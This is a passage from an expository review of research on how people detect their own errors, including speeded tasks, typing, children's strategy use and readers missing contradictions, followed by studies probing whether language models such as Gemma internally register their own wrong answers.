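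Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, place error detection within a broader theory of how people make decisions. In this theory, a person gathers small samples of evidence and adds them up until the total is high enough to trigger a response:

v(t) = v(t − 1) + δ + noise

The total, v, starts at zero. The average step, δ, measures how strongly the evidence favors the correct answer. The person gives that answer if v reaches +θ and the wrong one if it reaches −θ. A low θ makes responses fast, but a few unlucky samples can determine the answer.

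The total, v, continues to change after the response. Suppose δ is 0.1 and θ is 1. Right after an error, v is −1, but later samples still favor the correct answer on average. Ten more samples bring the expected total back to 0, and twenty bring it to +1. After a correct response, ten more samples raise the expected total from 1 to 2. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that makes a hasty decision and discovers its mistake as the remaining votes come in.

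In an experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pushed a handle to the left or right. The dots vanished when the hand started to move, but people sometimes changed direction mid-movement, more often to correct an error than to make one. They were presumably using evidence that their eyes had taken in too late to affect the first choice. Brain recordings in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* (2015) also show evidence building up after a choice, even when the stimulus has gone.

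This theory also explains why people are often certain they pressed the wrong key in a speeded task but rarely certain they misjudged a faint image. When a low θ causes the error, strong evidence that the response was wrong soon arrives. When δ is close to zero, waiting adds little evidence, and the person feels unsure.

Accumulated evidence can't fully explain how people become aware of their errors, because they correct some without noticing them. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that some further evaluation must come between correcting an error and reporting it. They describe an experiment that used payments to encourage people to report errors either freely or cautiously. The results were consistent with people having a graded sense of confidence and shifting the threshold at which they report an error. The Pe tracked that confidence, but the ERN did not. Fleming and Daw propose a related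 idea in their second-order model of confidence, in which people infer how well they did from information partly separate from the choice itself.

Dumsky and colleagues showed that people can detect an error without knowing the right answer. Their participants identified the middle letter in a string and knew that the key for the surrounding letters was always wrong. On a third of the trials, the middle letter never appeared, so participants couldn't know the right answer, but they could still realize that they had pressed the key for the surrounding letters. They reported 82% of these errors, about the same as when the middle letter was visible (84%). The errors made without the middle letter produced a Pe but no detectable ERN.

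These figures cover only the 21 of 33 participants who were good at detecting such errors. The absence of an ERN is also less certain than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on which correct trials serve as the baseline. Errors did not differ from one set of correct trials but showed a small, significant difference from another, which the researchers attribute to differences between the two sets. The behavioral result is more secure, and it shows that people can recognize an error from a rule they know, without having the right answer to compare it with.

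### Speech and typing

Speech, like most skilled action, is continuous, unlike the brief, separate key presses used in laboratory tasks. People often interrupt themselves to repair a wrong word. According to the psychologist Willem Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers monitor their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people. They hear the words they say aloud, and they can also inspect inner speech before saying it. Inspecting inner speech would explain why a speaker can stop after the first sound of a wrong word, before having time to hear and recognize it.

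If this is right, people who have trouble understanding speech should also miss more of their own errors. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), in *Is Comprehension Necessary for Error Detection?*, tested this in people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Their ability to detect their own errors did not correlate significantly with how well they understood speech, but it correlated strongly with estimates of their production skills. The researchers propose that the monitor uses conflict between competing words or sounds during production, much as in the key-press simulation. A speaker who says "dog" for "cat" would have both words active. When damage weakens production, several words may be equally active even when the speaker picks the right one, so conflict is no longer a useful sign of error.

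This result is evidence against the idea that people monitor their speech mainly through comprehension, at least when they have aphasia. Speakers can still use what they hear as a further check.

Typists also have more than one source of information about their errors. *What is left after an error?* reports that Rabbitt found in 1978 that skilled typists detect and correct errors well even with their hands covered and the text out of sight. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) made the screen differ from what skilled typists had typed. As the typists copied words, the computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and added errors to some words they had typed correctly.

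| What the fingers did | What the screen showed | Typing speed afterward | What the typist reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the word wrongly | The correct word | Slower | A correct word |
| Typed the word correctly | An error | No slowing | Their own error |

In Logan and Crump's experiments, a computer corrected some of the typists' errors and added others. The typists mostly took credit for the corrections and accepted blame for the added errors, but their typing speed depended on what their fingers had really done. Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors in two ways, one based on keystrokes and one based on the screen. So a typist may give a false report about an error even though part of the system registered what happened, and may slow down after an error without being able to report it.

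### Slips and mistakes

In all these errors, people did something other than what they meant to do. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason called such errors slips and distinguished them from mistakes, in which people do what they intended but the plan is wrong. Someone who means to divide by 12 but presses 13 on the calculator has made a slip, while someone who divides by 12 because they misremembered the formula has made a mistake.

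The brain's fast error signal, the ERN, seems to follow this distinction. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Dehaene, Posner and Tucker that found an ERN after slips but not after mistakes caused by failing to recall the correct rule. Research on the rapid cancellation of wrong actions has a similar limit. *Error Cancellation During Early Task Performance* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence came from hasty slips in tasks with simple, heavily practiced rules, where the correct response becomes active almost automatically.

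In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had ten people think aloud while solving two statistics problems, and had ten check each step after completing it. Participants detected 25 of 56 errors (45%) as they worked, and about half of the detected errors were computational. The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, so people miss some errors that they can fix when told to look. With so few participants and problems, the exact proportions could easily have been different.

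| Type of error | Share noticed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key in a simple choice | 80–95% | Ample time to report |
| Wrong key in a simple choice | 56% | Next stimulus after 150 ms |
| Wrong key for a briefly shown letter | 85% | Good detectors only |
| Glance toward a flash | 40% | Report at least a second later |
| Error in a statistics problem | 45% | Noticed while solving |

These rates come from different tasks and ways of reporting, so small differences between them mean little. They also don't form a simple scale from slips to mistakes, because people failed to notice most of their glances toward a flash, which are slips, and the statistics problems produced both slips and mistakes.

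The theories of error detection nevertheless give clear reasons to expect mistakes to be harder to notice. If a student chooses the wrong formula and applies it correctly, the action matches the intention, so comparing the two reveals no error. Conflict stays low because nothing has activated the correct formula. Further thought may not help either, because if the student misremembers the formula, each return to that memory adds support for the wrong answer. In the decision theory's terms, δ points in the wrong direction, and waiting makes the student more confident.

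Noticing a mistake therefore usually takes information from outside the plan. The participants in Allwood and Montgomery's study most often caught errors when a calculation gave an extreme value. Someone who gets a probability of 1.4 knows there is a mistake, even without knowing what it is. But a wrong method can also give a reasonable-looking number. Suppose a student wants the standard error of an average, a measure of its uncertainty, for 36 measurements with a standard deviation of 12. The correct answer is 12 divided by the square root of 36, or 2. A student who forgets the square root gets 0.33, which will look wrong only if the student has some idea of how large the answer should be.

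## Why do people who can check their work often fail to do it?

A student who forgets the square root in a standard error may know the formula well, and find the mistake as soon as a teacher suggests another look. Since the 1960s, developmental psychologists have studied this pattern, in which someone has an ability but doesn't use it unprompted, starting with children's strategies for remembering things.

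### Production deficiency

In 1966, John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky showed children seven pictures and pointed to several of them in turn. The children then had to point to the same pictures in the same order, either immediately or after 15 seconds. Repeating the pictures' names is a good way to remember the order, but nobody suggested it. During the delay, the children wore a toy space helmet with the visor down, so that a researcher trained in lip-reading could watch their mouths without their noticing. Only 2 of 20 kindergartners ever named the pictures, compared with 12 of 20 second graders and 17 of 20 fifth graders.

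Flavell and his colleagues interpreted this as a production deficiency. *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977) defines the term by two conditions: a child doesn't use a suitable strategy spontaneously, but can use it after training and then performs better. If a child uses the strategy and it doesn't help, the child has a mediational deficiency. Researchers can establish only the first condition by watching children's lips, so they also have to teach the strategy and see whether children use it and perform better.

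In 1967, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell started with 89 children in Minnesota and picked out first graders who rarely or never rehearsed when memorizing pictures. They taught these children to whisper the pictures' names, and the children then remembered about as well as those who had rehearsed without being taught. When the researchers made whispering optional, more than half of the trained children stopped, and their recall fell to its earlier level. They had just used the strategy successfully, so lack of ability can't explain why they dropped it.

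The age at which children start to rehearse is less certain than the 1966 results suggest. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with almost a thousand children.

| Age | Ever named the pictures, 1966 | Ever named them, 2021 | Named them on at least half the trials, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
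| 5 | 10% | 76% | 40% |
| 6 | Not tested | 89% | 56% |
| 7 | 60% | 93% | 66% |
| 10 | 85% | 94% | 77% |

The children in the replication had 16 trials instead of 6, so they had more chances to name a picture at least once. That can't be the whole explanation, because only one of the 20 kindergartners in 1966 named pictures three or more times. Still, the replication confirmed that older children rehearse more, and that five- and six-year-olds who rehearse remember more than those who don't. Most five-year-olds rehearsed on only some trials, so a production deficiency looks more like inconsistent rehearsal than a complete absence of it.

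People sometimes skip a useful strategy because it takes effort. AuBuchon, Elliott and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data from the replication and found that, between ages 5 and 7, the time a child took to name a picture predicted whether the child named pictures spontaneously during the memory task. The relationship had disappeared by age 10. Naming presumably takes more effort for a child who does it slowly, and may leave less attention for the pictures.

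Children also may not realize they need a strategy. Brown and Campione (1977), in *Memory Strategies in Learning*, describe a study of children with mild intellectual disabilities who looked at ten pictures and predicted how many they would remember. Only 21% of the younger group and 31% of the older group came within two of their true score, and most of the others predicted all ten. A child who expects to remember everything has no reason to rehearse. Kennedy and Miller (1976) found that children were more likely to keep rehearsing if an experimenter had made clear that it improved their recall. But knowing about memory doesn't guarantee using that knowledge, and Kramer and Engle (1981) considered the evidence weak that the two are linked.

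Some children need only a hint to use a helpful strategy, while others need more prompting. In *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children* (1968), 80 kindergartners and first graders did a memory task that they could make easier with a nonverbal aid, and the kindergartners needed stronger suggestions than the first graders before they used it. Prompts to language models also vary in strength, so the size of a production deficiency depends on which prompt researchers choose.

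Brown and DeLoache criticized this line of research because it showed what children failed to do but not what they did instead. A child who doesn't rehearse might be picturing the objects, guessing or daydreaming, and each would call for different help.

### Readers who miss contradictions

Checking whether a text makes sense is closer to self-monitoring than rehearsal is, because readers have to notice their own failure to understand. In 1977, Ellen Markman gave first, second and third graders instructions for a game or a magic trick but left out something essential. The youngest children often didn't realize that anything was missing until they tried to follow the instructions.

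Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, asked children to judge whether short essays made sense. In one essay, there was no light at the bottom of the ocean, yet fish there recognized their food by its color. Even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with contradictions this obvious, although they could recall the text well. In follow-up studies, Markman had children repeat the conflicting sentences to make sure they had both in mind, or warned them that the essay had a problem. She concluded that third to sixth graders do not spontaneously make comparisons that they are capable of making.

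*What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* instead attributes these failures more to children's difficulty storing both statements in memory than to a failure to compare them. If so, some of these children could not have made the check, because they did not remember both statements. Telling them to look for problems could still help by making them read more carefully the first time.

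Adults miss contradictions too, even with the text in front of them. *The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) describes two preliminary studies in which students read a 1,600-word text about visual perception. A passage near the end contradicted what the earlier text implied, yet more than 90% of the students were fairly or very certain they understood the passage. In interviews after the second study, the researchers found no student who had noticed the contradiction but kept quiet about it.

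In the main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues made the contradictions more direct and told 94 students to search for them. The conflicting sentences were next to each other at the end of the text. In one text, for example, a sentence reported that voters often changed which candidates they preferred, and the next explained "this stability" in their opinions. In another version, the last sentence presented the stability as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). Students read texts of either one or three paragraphs and then rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

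| Length of text | Conflicting information presented as | Students who missed it | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already established | 5 of 47 | 3 of 47 |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 | 7 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | Already established | 17 of 47 | 11 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 | 24 of 47 |

The last column shows the percentage of readers who had what Glenberg and colleagues call the illusion of knowing, meaning they failed to understand the text but were confident that they had. It ranged from 6% to 51%, depending on the text. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back for what it refers to, which exposes the conflict, but that readers simply add new information to what they already have.

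Students also gave false alarms, reporting a contradiction in the last two sentences of texts that had none 15% of the time when the text had one paragraph and 19% when it had three. They detected 79% of the real contradictions in the short texts and 51% in the long ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for the short texts and 0.9 for the long ones, so the extra paragraphs made students worse at telling contradictory endings from sound ones. If students had only become more cautious about reporting contradictions, false alarms would have fallen too, but they didn't.

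The students' ratings were little help in finding the misses. Students gave a low rating in 32% of cases where they missed the contradiction and in 20% of cases where they found it. To explain such uninformative ratings, *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987) proposes that people judge their understanding of a text by whether they consider themselves experts in its subject. A physics student might then claim to understand all physics texts about equally well, including those they misread.

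Prior beliefs can also hide a contradiction. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, readers who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two conflicting statements or neither, and sometimes they explained the conflict away. The paper attributes this to readers trusting their overall interpretation too much, though they otherwise interpret text normally. DeepSeek-R1 similarly dismissed the conflicting fraction as a distractor in its reasoning on the yarn problem in PCBench.

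### What triggers a check

Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a phrase that refers to nothing they have read. This saves readers from repeatedly stopping to test themselves, and it works well when most texts make sense. But they can miss errors that nothing alerts them to. Readers new to a subject may be the most likely to miss these errors, since they know too little for a false statement to seem odd.

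In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook asked people to give the first answer that came to mind on reasoning problems and to rate how right it felt. Participants could then take as long as they wanted to reconsider. In all four experiments, the less right an answer felt, the longer people spent rethinking it and the more likely they were to change it. First answers that came quickly felt more right.

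The feeling of rightness is a kind of retrospective confidence. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it is monitoring, and the decision to reconsider is control. An answer can come quickly because it is right, but also because it is familiar or because the question resembles an easier one. In the last two cases, control works normally and people still don't check, because the answer feels right. Thompson and colleagues measured this feeling without manipulating it, so their experiments don't prove that it causes the rethinking. A hard problem could both weaken the feeling and lead people to rethink.

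Attempts to get people to check their work by making a task feel harder have mostly failed. A well-known 2007 experiment found that people solved more trick questions when the font was hard to read. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined its data with those from 16 replication attempts and found no effect on the number of correct answers. Perhaps readers blame the font for their slow reading and so don't take it as a sign that they should check their answers.

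Whether people check their work also depends on their goals. Glenberg and colleagues had told their students to expect true-false questions, and they suspect this encouraged students to focus on individual sentences. Students expecting to write an essay might have tried to fit the whole text together and caught more contradictions. When someone's goal is to finish a worksheet, a plausible answer already meets it, and checking takes time with no visible benefit unless it finds an error.

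### Sensing an error without acting on it

People may sometimes get a signal and not follow it up. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, filmed third and sixth graders as they read stories one sentence at a time. Both groups read inconsistent sentences more slowly than consistent ones, but the sixth graders were more likely to look back at them and to report them afterward. The inconsistency evidently affected the younger children's reading, but this doesn't show that they knew something was wrong, because an unexpected sentence takes longer to read even if the reader never works out why. The same caution applies to the rise in surprisal that Cetoli measured in language models after replacing a word.

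Similar evidence comes from adults solving the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) compared this problem with an easy version in which the bat costs $1, so 10 cents is right. People who answered 10 cents to both versions were less confident in their answer to the original.

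De Neys and his colleagues take this as a sign that people who get the problem wrong partly sense their error. If so, the failure is partly one of control, because people had doubts and didn't act on them. But the original problem is also harder to read, which could lower people's confidence without their sensing a specific error. A small drop in confidence may also be too weak a signal to justify starting again.

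Sometimes checking doesn't help. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies of mostly this one problem, with more than 72,000 participants, and tried many ways of getting people to reflect. Participants often still gave the wrong answer, and many kept it even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. These people don't fit the definition of a production deficiency, which requires performance to improve once the person uses the strategy.

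### What prompts do to people

Metacognitive prompts are questions or reminders that get students to plan, monitor or evaluate their work, such as "Do I understand this page?" Guo (2022) combined experiments on these prompts in computer-based learning and found that they raised learning outcomes by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. That is a useful gain for a simple intervention, but prompts can also help by keeping students at work for longer, so the gain isn't necessarily due to better monitoring.

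It is less clear whether the benefit lasts after the prompts stop. Bannert and colleagues (2015) had university students choose their own prompts for a session in which they learned from web pages. Three weeks later, in a second session without prompts, these students still did better than a comparison group on questions that required applying what they had learned. Choosing the prompts may have helped because it made the students think about when they would need them.

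Short training in a memory strategy often wears off, as it did for the children whom Keeney and colleagues taught to whisper. Longer training can make the strategy a habit, but the habit may stay tied to the task on which it was learned. Brown and Campione describe a program in which children with mild intellectual disabilities practiced rehearsal over 12 days. Six months later, 8 of the 10 children tested again were still rehearsing. But on a different memory task that also called for rehearsal, the same children showed no sign of it and did no better than children without training.

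Training children to judge their own memory had mixed results too. In the study with the ten pictures, some children practiced predicting and then recalling, and an experimenter told half of them how many pictures they had got right. Among the younger children who had started with unrealistic predictions, 62% of those who received this feedback became realistic by the next day, compared with 9% of those who didn't. About 65% of the older children improved whether or not they received feedback. Failure alone may therefore not be enough to correct a less mature learner's overconfidence.

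Prompts also create a problem for researchers, because asking people about their thinking can change it, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Double, Birney and Walker (2018) reviewed experiments in which people studied words and predicted how well they would remember each one. Making the predictions improved memory for pairs of related words, possibly because the question draws attention to the connection between them, but had no clear effect on memory for unrelated pairs.

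Asking people how confident they are in an answer they've just given can also affect their performance. In experiments with Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, Double and Birney (2017) found that giving confidence ratings helped people who trusted their reasoning ability and hurt those who didn't. The ratings may remind people of their beliefs about themselves. Because these effects can cancel out, the average score could change little even if most people's performance changed.

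A study in which people report their confidence after every answer can't measure how well they monitor themselves unprompted. Reading times, pauses and spontaneous corrections are better measures of that, but harder to interpret. A prompt that changes behavior is less of a problem when the aim is to reduce errors, which is why checklists build the prompt into the task.

### What carries over to language models

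Nelson and Narens wrote about any "system that monitors itself", and production deficiency is also defined by what a system does rather than what it is made of. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a model has a production deficiency, provided the test is as demanding as the one for children. PCBench meets only part of that standard. Models reported far more flaws when asked, but without a count of false alarms, nobody can tell whether their checking improved.

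The functional counterpart of the illusion of knowing is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Researchers can count such answers in the same way for people and models. Comparing the counts shows how often confidence fails to warn of an error, but similar counts could have different causes.

Keeney and colleagues' final test is harder to apply to language models. The children remembered their training and chose whether to keep using it. A model in a new conversation normally has no record of an earlier instruction, so it would be unsurprising if it stopped checking. A closer comparison would keep the earlier checks in the conversation, remove the standing instruction and give the model another problem. Even then, a model that kept checking might only be copying a pattern in the text.

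Similar behavior isn't enough to show that human explanations based on effort or feelings also apply to models. People who are slow to name pictures have a reason to avoid naming them, but a model doesn't get tired, and if it tends to give short answers, that tendency presumably comes from its training. Models also have no direct equivalent of a feeling of rightness that depends on how quickly an answer comes to mind, because they do about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. The probability a model gives to a token might play a similar role. To test this, researchers would need to change that signal inside the model without changing the problem, and see whether the model checked its work more or less often.

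Some children miss contradictions because they have forgotten one of the statements. Forgetting may not be needed to explain the same failure in models, which usually have both statements in context. Glenberg and colleagues' students also had both sentences in front of them, and in the hardest condition most of them still missed the conflict. Models, too, evidently miss contradictions between statements they have access to.

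## Does a model register its own errors before anyone asks?

When a model leaves an error in its answer, it may not have registered that anything was wrong, which is a failure of monitoring, or it may have registered a problem and not corrected it, which is a failure of control. Researchers often can't tell which happened from the finished text, so they also examine the model's activations, the numbers its network computes for each token at each layer.

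A sign of doubt can expose an error only if it can conflict with the answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out when such a conflict is possible in people, and researchers have since applied their account to language models.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Suppose a person judges whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person gets a noisy internal sample, X_act, centered on d, and answers "right" if the sample is above zero and "left" if it isn't. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, given the evidence the person has when judging the answer.

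In a first-order model, that evidence is X_act itself. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|/σ²))

Because |X_act| is never negative, confidence never falls below 0.5. If the dots move right but the sample is −0.4, the person wrongly answers "left", and with σ = 1, confidence in that answer is 0.69. Any sample that favored "right" would have made the person answer "right", so the person can feel unsure of an answer but can never conclude that the other one is more likely.

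A second-order model adds another sample, X_conf, which is partly independent of the first. The person judges their own answer by combining this sample with the answer itself, much as they would judge somebody else's. The answer counts as evidence because people are usually right.

Suppose the two samples are independent and both have σ = 1, so that the person answers correctly 84% of the time. After the answer "left", that accuracy alone gives odds of 5.3 to 1 for "left". If X_conf is 1.5, it favors "right" by e³, about 20 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 3.8 to 1 for "right", and confidence in the answer "left" drops to 0.21. A weaker X_conf of 0.5 would leave confidence at 0.66, and the person would not notice the error. This person would detect about 57% of errors and wrongly reject about 3% of correct answers.

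In Fleming and Daw's simulations, error detection depends on the second sample being accurate and not too closely correlated with the first. If the two samples are identical, the model becomes first-order again and detects no errors. Evidence that arrives after a decision, as in Yeung and Summerfield's account of error detection, also allows confidence to fall below 0.5, because the later total of evidence can contradict the earlier one.

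Kumaran and colleagues treat the probabilities of a language model's answer tokens as the first-order signal. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, so a checker that compared the options using only those probabilities would pick the same token again.

A first-order system could detect some errors on open questions, so their conclusion that it can't detect errors goes too far. A trivia question has many possible answers, and the most probable one might have a probability of just 20%. A first-order checker could reasonably flag that answer as probably wrong, even though it couldn't rate any other answer as more likely.

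### Gemma's judgments of its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues looked for a second-order signal in Gemma 3 27B, using 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, Gemma answered the trivia question again.

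Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors, but about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. In both groups, about a third of the new answers were right.

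The researchers then examined the activations at the newline character straight after the answer. In a model like Gemma, the activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The newline came before the request to verify the answer, so its activations couldn't be a response to that request.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a weighted sum of activations, to find out what the newline's activations contained. They compared the probes with the best predictions they could make from behavioral measures, such as Gemma's stated confidence and its token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for each prediction, where 0.5 is chance.

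| What is being predicted | Answers included | Behavioral measures | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma will endorse the answer | All | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Whether Gemma will endorse the answer | Wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma will change the answer | Wrong answers | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer will be right | Wrong answers that Gemma changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

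The main result is in the second row. Given one wrong answer that Gemma will reject and another that it will endorse, the probe ranks them correctly about 96% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.892 for what appears to be the same comparison, still far better than the behavioral measures.

The probe was much worse at predicting which errors Gemma could fix. Its AUROC was 0.614, which is better than chance but a poor basis for deciding which answers to retry. The AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B was slightly higher, at 0.679. Gemma's rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 when it judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o instead of its own. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly on its own, so the probe may partly have picked up whether Gemma could answer the question.

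### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They first replaced the answer's tokens with an average over many answers, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was evaluating. Gemma's sensitivity to errors, d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer.

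Restoring the newline at layer 30 of Gemma's 62 layers brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer at an earlier layer recovered all of it. Restoring the token just after the newline had no effect, even though a probe could also predict Gemma's verdict from that token.

When the researchers did the opposite and erased only the newline's activations, Gemma detected errors as well as before. Erasing the last answer token's activations at layer 22 eliminated detection. At layer 27, erasing them reduced d′ to 0.82, and erasing the newline's as well reduced it to 0.31. The newline therefore seems to hold a second copy of information that Gemma can use but doesn't depend on.

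That information might simply be the answer, which Gemma could evaluate later. An earlier study by the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), makes this less likely. The researchers moved the newline's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's stated confidence in a high-confidence one. Activations from another high-confidence answer did not lower it, even though they also came from a different question.

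The earlier study also tested whether the activations at the newline merely summarize how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the newline activations explained a further 38%. This is good evidence of a separate, second-order signal, but it doesn't show that the signal is accurate.

### Predicting the verdict is not detecting the error

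The researchers trained the main probe to predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness.

The 0.958 suggests that Gemma did not detect most of the errors it missed in this experiment, which would make them failures of monitoring rather than failures of control, where a model detects an error but doesn't report it. The probe could separate the two groups of wrong answers this well only if the errors that Gemma later endorsed were already represented as acceptable at the newline.

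Gemma is a partial exception. It changed 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed, and a newline probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the behavioral measures. Gemma's activations apparently contained some sign of doubt about these answers even though it had endorsed them.

The second-order signal also predicted correctness no better than the first-order one. Gemma's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for its token probabilities. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the second sample was fairly independent but noisy. Some errors may also mislead both signals. If a model has learned the wrong author for a book, that false fact could both produce the answer and make it look right afterward, as a misremembered formula can for a student.

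We should also expect a probe to predict the verdict fairly well even if Gemma hasn't yet evaluated anything. The request to verify was always the same, and greedy decoding involves no chance, so the question and answer fully determined the verdict. A rich enough representation of both could therefore predict it. A classifier that used only words and lengths reached an AUROC of just 0.564, which rules out the crudest version of this explanation. The patching and transplant experiments are stronger evidence than the probe because they changed what Gemma did.

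The same paper includes a test that might seem to show that Gemma favors its own work. On 1,929 of the questions, Gemma judged four kinds of wrong answer:

| Source of the wrong answer | Share that Gemma endorsed |
|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 59% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a plausible answer | 31% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a clearly wrong answer on the topic | 11% |
| GPT-4o, asked for an unrelated answer | 2% |

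But Gemma's own errors are the wrong answers most plausible to it, so they should be harder for it to reject regardless of who wrote them. The prompts also labeled Gemma's answers "Your answer" in the main experiment and the others "The candidate's answer". The comparison shows that Gemma rejects implausible answers more readily, but it can't isolate the effect of authorship.

### Reading an answer and writing one

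The newline signal was spontaneous in the narrow sense that nobody had yet asked Gemma to verify the answer. But the researchers recorded the activations while Gemma read its answer in a new prompt, not while it wrote the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues argue in the earlier study that this makes no difference, because a model computes the same activations for a given text whether it wrote the text or received it. That is correct if everything before the newline is identical, but the prompts in this study differed. The instructions to rate confidence came at the start of the prompt when Gemma wrote its answers, but after the answer when Gemma read it back. The second prompt also included a notice that Gemma would see an answer it had given before, which hints that some kind of judgment will follow. The later study dropped this notice but labeled the answer "Your answer".

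Gemma had already been asked to assess itself when it wrote the answer, and it was only reading the answer when nobody had asked yet. The experiments therefore show that Gemma starts to evaluate a finished answer as soon as it reads it, but not that it does this when answering an ordinary question. Researchers could test this by asking plain questions that don't mention confidence or checking, and applying the same probe to the newline after each answer.

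Even finding the same signal would be evidence only of spontaneous monitoring, because a model that stops as soon as it has answered can't go on to act on a doubt.

### Reasoning models in mid-solution

A reasoning model keeps writing after it reaches an answer, and often reaches several before its final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these intermediate answers to look for signs of correctness during the reasoning. They split the reasoning of six models at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and had another model label each intermediate answer as right or wrong. Unlike Gemma's newline probe, their probes were trained to predict correctness, using these labels and the activations at the end of each segment.

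For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the AUROC was 0.84 on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, 0.82 on grade-school problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was above 0.9 on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, but that test covered only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

The probes didn't always work on new kinds of problem. One trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, which is close to guessing. The probe may have learned features of correct mathematical work instead of a general sign that an answer is right. The probe trained on logic puzzles transferred better, scoring 0.74 to 0.81 on the three sets of mathematics problems.

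Zhang and colleagues could also predict correctness partway through a segment, before the model had written the intermediate answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through and 79% at its best. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so labeling every one as right would have been nearly as accurate as the best probe. The AUROC isn't inflated by this imbalance, so it gives better evidence that the signal exists.

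The models didn't make full use of the information in their activations about whether an answer was right. The Llama-based model kept checking answers that the probe had already rated as probably right. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it as soon as the probe gave an answer at least a 90% chance of being right, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and was just as accurate. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%.

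In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring with weak control. But the probe learned from thousands of answers that someone else had marked, and the information it extracts isn't necessarily in a form that the rest of the network can use. The wasted effort also came from rechecking right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model passes over an error that the probe could detect in its activations.

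Other researchers have identified parts of a network that a model uses to check itself. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its solutions. They found similar components in a general reasoning model, but Countdown is unusually easy to check because it only requires comparing the result with the target.

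### Can a model report its own activations?

If a model can't put its internal signals into words, a signal of error could exist without reaching the user. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this with a version of neurofeedback. In human neurofeedback, people see a score based on their own brain activity, such as a measure of fear while they look at pictures of spiders, and try to change it.

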